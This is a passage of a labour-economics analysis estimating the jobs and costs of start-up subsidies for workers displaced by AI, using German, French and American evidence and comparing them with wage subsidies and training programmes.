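Suppose AI displaced one million workers in a country with a subsidy like Germany's. American employers have blamed AI for about 13,000 job cuts a month in 2026, and at that pace reaching one million cuts would take more than six years.

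If a million workers were displaced and took up the subsidy at the German rate of 3% to 10% of the unemployed, 30,000 to 100,000 would start subsidised firms. If the subsidy raised employment among them by 14.5 to 22 percentage points, as it did in Germany, 4,350 to 22,000 more people would be in work about four and a half years later, or 0.4% to 2.2% of those displaced.

The average German payment before 2011 was €13,100, so payments would total €0.4 billion to €1.3 billion, or €60,000 to €90,000 per additional person in work. Subtracting the benefit that founders gave up reduces the cost to about €4,900 per founder, or €22,000 to €34,000 per additional person in work.

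Take-up accounts for most of the range. If take-up were 0.3% to 1%, as in New York and Oregon, there would be 3,000 to 10,000 founders. If the scheme raised employment by 3 to 4 points, as the last American pilot did, even 100,000 founders would mean at most 4,000 more people in work.

These figures leave out the people the founders hire and the jobs that existing firms lose. Bellmann and colleagues found that German firms, including those that had closed, averaged 0.89 full-time-equivalent employees per male founder and 0.58 per female founder before the cutback, and 0.54 and 0.44 after it. Across men and women, these averages come to about 0.8 before and 0.5 after.

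The table below estimates the effect on total employment for every 100 founders. It assumes that 30 of them would have started the same firm anyway and that 65% of the other 70 are still running their firms after about four and a half years. The displacement rates come from the French study, which found that small existing firms lost 33 jobs for every 100 created if every new founder counts as a job, and 89 if only employees count. The higher rate would also apply to founders if existing owners gave up their businesses in the same proportion as their employees lost jobs.

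| Per 100 subsidised founders | Unfavourable case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Founders still running firms that owe their existence to the subsidy | 46 | 46 |
| Employees in those firms | 35 | 56 |
| Jobs lost at existing firms | −72 | −34 |
| Net jobs | 9 | 68 |
| Founders who would otherwise have had a paid job | −32 | −24 |
| Net jobs if nobody else takes those paid jobs | −23 | 44 |

With 100,000 founders, the result therefore ranges from a loss of 23,000 jobs to a gain of 68,000. The scheme can lose jobs in the unfavourable case because some founders would otherwise have found paid work, and because their firms take customers from others. If nobody fills the jobs that founders passed up, the scheme raises employment only if displacement is below about 60% in the unfavourable case or 75% in the favourable one.

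A middle case, with 60,000 founders and 50% displacement, produces about 27,000 net jobs if other unemployed people take the paid jobs that founders passed up, and about 11,000 if nobody does. The higher figure is more realistic, because many people would compete for each opening after a wave of layoffs, but it is still under 3% of the million.

The cost per job of French support is just as uncertain. *Internet Appendix for “Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?”* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the French reform produced a net gain of between 1,000 and 16,000 jobs a year. The unemployment fund paid founders about €140 million a year and saved about €45 million because some left unemployment sooner. Each net job therefore cost between €6,000 and €95,000.

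Insurance costs much less per founder than a German-style subsidy. In the French labour force survey, about 70% of formerly unemployed founders earned more than their benefit, so the fund paid an average of only about €2,000 per founder a year, though that average comes from just 38 people. At that average, insuring 30,000 to 100,000 founders would cost €60 million to €200 million a year. The cost would rise in a slump, when more founders earn too little, and would roughly double if the share needing a top-up rose from 30% to 60%.

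### Weaker founders and crowded trades

The estimate assumes that founders would be as capable as past participants. To get more than 10% of displaced workers to join, a government would have to pay more or lower its requirements, and either change would bring in people who had not thought starting a business was worth the risk.

In 2003, Germany added the Ich-AG, a start-up subsidy for people with low or no unemployment benefit. Caliendo and Künn (2013), in *Regional Effect Heterogeneity of Start-Up Subsidies for the Unemployed*, followed 715 men who took the Ich-AG and 1,096 who took the bridging allowance. The Ich-AG men had fewer qualifications and less work experience. After 56 months, about 60% of them were still self-employed, compared with about 70% of the men on the bridging allowance.

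The difference in hiring was much larger, with about 0.3 employees per Ich-AG founder and 1.2 per bridging-allowance founder. These figures multiply the share still in business by the share with employees and the average number of employees. Yet the Ich-AG raised the chance of being in work by at least 20 percentage points, at least as much as the bridging allowance did. The men who took it had fewer other options, so even a modest business left them better off.

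Wider take-up would therefore probably not ruin the programme for participants, but it would create fewer jobs for other people. In the unfavourable case above, replacing the 35 employees with 21 would cut the net gain from nine jobs per 100 founders to about seven. In the favourable case, the net gain would fall from 68 to about 45.

Caliendo and Künn warn against expanding these schemes for this reason, and because subsidies cost a lot and attract people who register as unemployed just to get them. France's reform is more encouraging, since the additional founders it drew in were no more likely to fail than others.

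Crowding would be a bigger problem. The number of new French firms rose by about a quarter between 2003 and 2005, according to *Does Unemployment Insurance Change the Selection into Entrepreneurship?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2017). The paper's appendix lists the industries that contributed most to the rise in firm creation after 2002, and 20 of them accounted for 58% of it.

French founders came from many different jobs but still ended up in a few trades. Workers displaced by AI would come from a narrower range of jobs. Designers, marketers and customer-service staff would mostly offer services they already know, and others would tend to choose businesses that need little money to open, such as consulting or online retail.

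The French results give a rough idea of how much new firms could harm existing ones. A 14-point rise in firm creation went with a fall of 2.2 points in the yearly job growth of small existing firms. If the losses grew in proportion, a rise three times as large would cut their growth by 6.6 points a year. That would mean about 340 fewer jobs a year in an industry whose small firms employed 5,200 people. Some of the people who lost their jobs as a result would then need help themselves, although no employer had blamed AI for their layoff.

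Assuming proportional losses may be too optimistic. Customers of French masons and electricians still needed someone to do the work, whereas AI lets some customers stop buying copywriting or simple websites. More founders would then share a smaller market, and some would compete with established firms whose costs are permanently lower.

A programme could reduce crowding by spreading its founders across trades and towns, for example by limiting the number of new graphic designers it supports in each city. But officials would have to guess which trades had room for more firms, and the founders they turned away might have succeeded.

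### If paid jobs disappear too

Many subsidised founders do well because they can return to paid work. In the German data, about 21% of the men who had taken the bridging allowance were in paid jobs after 56 months. Fewer British founders could do so in the 1980s, when unemployment was high. A founder whose business fails after a wave of AI layoffs may find that their old occupation has shrunk further.

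The comparison group depends on paid jobs even more. Of every 100 men on the bridging allowance, about 69 were self-employed and 21 had paid jobs, so 90 were in work. The subsidy raised the share in work by about 17 percentage points on average, which implies that 73 of every 100 similar men without it were in work, most of them as employees.

If a third of all paid jobs then disappeared while every business survived, 83 of the 100 founders would still be working, compared with 49 of the 100 non-participants. The measured effect would double to 34 points, even though both groups would be worse off. If a quarter of the founders' firms also closed, the effect would fall back to 17 points, and if half closed, it would be zero. The effect therefore depends on how well small firms survive compared with paid jobs.

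Caliendo and Künn provide some evidence that they can. They divided 176 German employment-agency districts into three groups by their unemployment rate in 2003. Within each group, they compared male founders with matched male non-participants.

| After 56 months | High unemployment (average 17.8%) | Medium (9.7%) | Low (6.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging allowance: effect on the share in work | +23.7 points | +14.1 points | +13.9 points |
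| Bridging allowance: still self-employed | 70.5% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Bridging allowance: net monthly earnings | €1,601 | €2,114 | €2,273 |
| Ich-AG: effect on the share in work | +20.2 points | +21.5 points | +23.1 points |
| Ich-AG: still self-employed | 62.8% | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Ich-AG: net monthly earnings | €1,386 | €1,547 | €1,452 |

The bridging allowance made the most difference where unemployment was highest, because founders there were about as likely to stay in business as founders elsewhere, while non-participants were much less likely to find work. Grouping the districts by economic output per person gave almost the same result. However, founders in the weakest districts earned nearly €700 a month less than those in the strongest and hired fewer people.

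A larger effect in bad times is therefore plausible and would partly offset the problems of scale. If the effect in high-unemployment districts applied to the million displaced workers, about 23,700 more of the 100,000 founders would be in work than without the programme, slightly above the top of the earlier range.

But the evidence is weaker than it first looks. The effect was practically the same at 9.7% unemployment as at 6.6%, and differed only in the high group, where every district had a rate of at least 13%. The American rate was 4.0% in November 2026, and it would rise by only about 0.6 points even if a million Americans lost their jobs to AI and none found work.

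The Ich-AG's effects followed no clear pattern across districts. Its effect after 56 months was largest in the districts with the lowest unemployment, though the differences were small. Caliendo and Künn found that similar men without the subsidy were about as likely to be in work in the weakest districts as elsewhere. Office workers displaced by AI are more like recipients of the bridging allowance, so the first two columns of its results are probably the better guide for them.

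The high-unemployment districts were mostly places that had been poor for some time. More than four in five of the men lived in districts that were still in the same group almost five years later. Residents had already adjusted their spending, and businesses their prices. By contrast, a town that loses several large employers within a year might see local demand fall just as hundreds of new firms open.

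British research cited by Caliendo and Künn found that rising unemployment pushes people into self-employment where unemployment starts out low, but reduces start-ups where it is already high, perhaps because there are too few customers. Take-up could therefore fall in the places that need the programme most.

The larger effect is also an effect on participants, not on the number of jobs in a district. Caliendo and Künn assume that subsidised founders do not affect anyone else's chances of work. They consider this reasonable because 254,000 people entered the two schemes in 2003, when 7.6 million people became unemployed. The assumption would be much less reasonable for 5,000 subsidised designers in one city, who could take work from designers in the comparison group.

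### Effects on the whole labour market

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring employment across whole regions, which also counts non-participants' losses. Nobody has done this for start-up subsidies separately from other programmes, but there is good evidence of this kind on training and wage subsidies.

The main difficulty in measuring the programmes' effects is that governments spend more where unemployment is rising, which makes programmes look harmful. Unterhofer and Wunsch (2022), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies*, addressed this by tracking employment every quarter in 115 German labour markets between 2005 and 2018. They used commuting data to draw the boundaries of these markets, which often cross the borders of several employment agencies. Each agency chooses its own mix of programmes, partly in response to conditions in the rest of its territory,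 so they used the mix in those outside areas to predict what the agencies did inside the labour market.

Longer vocational training and short courses had no significant effect on overall employment. Training may have slightly reduced the number of people on unemployment insurance in the long run, but some of those who left it seem to have moved onto welfare instead of into jobs. Other studies have found that German training raises participants' own employment in the long run, so much of their gain may have come at the expense of people who would otherwise have got the same jobs.

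Wage subsidies did better. They pay employers up to half the wage of a hard-to-place worker, such as an older or long-term unemployed person. When the share of insured jobseekers on these subsidies rose by 10 percentage points, the share of the labour force in unsubsidised jobs eventually rose by 2.9 points. About four-fifths of that increase matched a fall in the number of people on welfare, and the rest a fall in the number of workers who needed benefits on top of their wages.

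The 2.9-point estimate looks too large, though its direction is more trustworthy than its size. People on unemployment insurance made up only 2% to 6% of the labour force, so a 10-point rise in the share of them on wage subsidies would cover at most 0.6% of the labour force. To produce a 2.9-point effect, each subsidised place would have had to lead to about five lasting jobs as successive workers passed through it. About 5% of insured jobseekers were on wage subsidies after 2013, so a 10-point rise would also mean tripling the programme, well beyond what most regions tried.

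A founder on a start-up subsidy competes with people who received no help, as a trainee does, though for customers instead of vacancies. Like a worker on a wage subsidy, the founder starts working immediately. The training results and the French figures on small existing firms both suggest that a gain of 14.5 to 22 points for founders could shrink to very little across the economy.

The rules for wage subsidies may explain part of their success. The subsidies go to people who would otherwise struggle to find a job, and after the subsidy ends, employers must keep the worker for the same length of time again. Unterhofer and Wunsch found the largest employment gains among workers over 50. A start-up scheme could similarly give priority to displaced workers who are older or have been searching for several months, although this would exclude some of the most promising founders.

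A German wage subsidy cost about €4,150 per participant in 2009, slightly less than the estimated net cost of a start-up subsidy, and there was stronger evidence that it benefited the economy as a whole. While employers are hiring, a wage subsidy is the better use of the money for most displaced workers. But it needs an employer with a vacancy, and there would be fewer vacancies if AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once. A start-up subsidy can still help someone in a town where no one is hiring, as long as people there can afford what the new firm sells.
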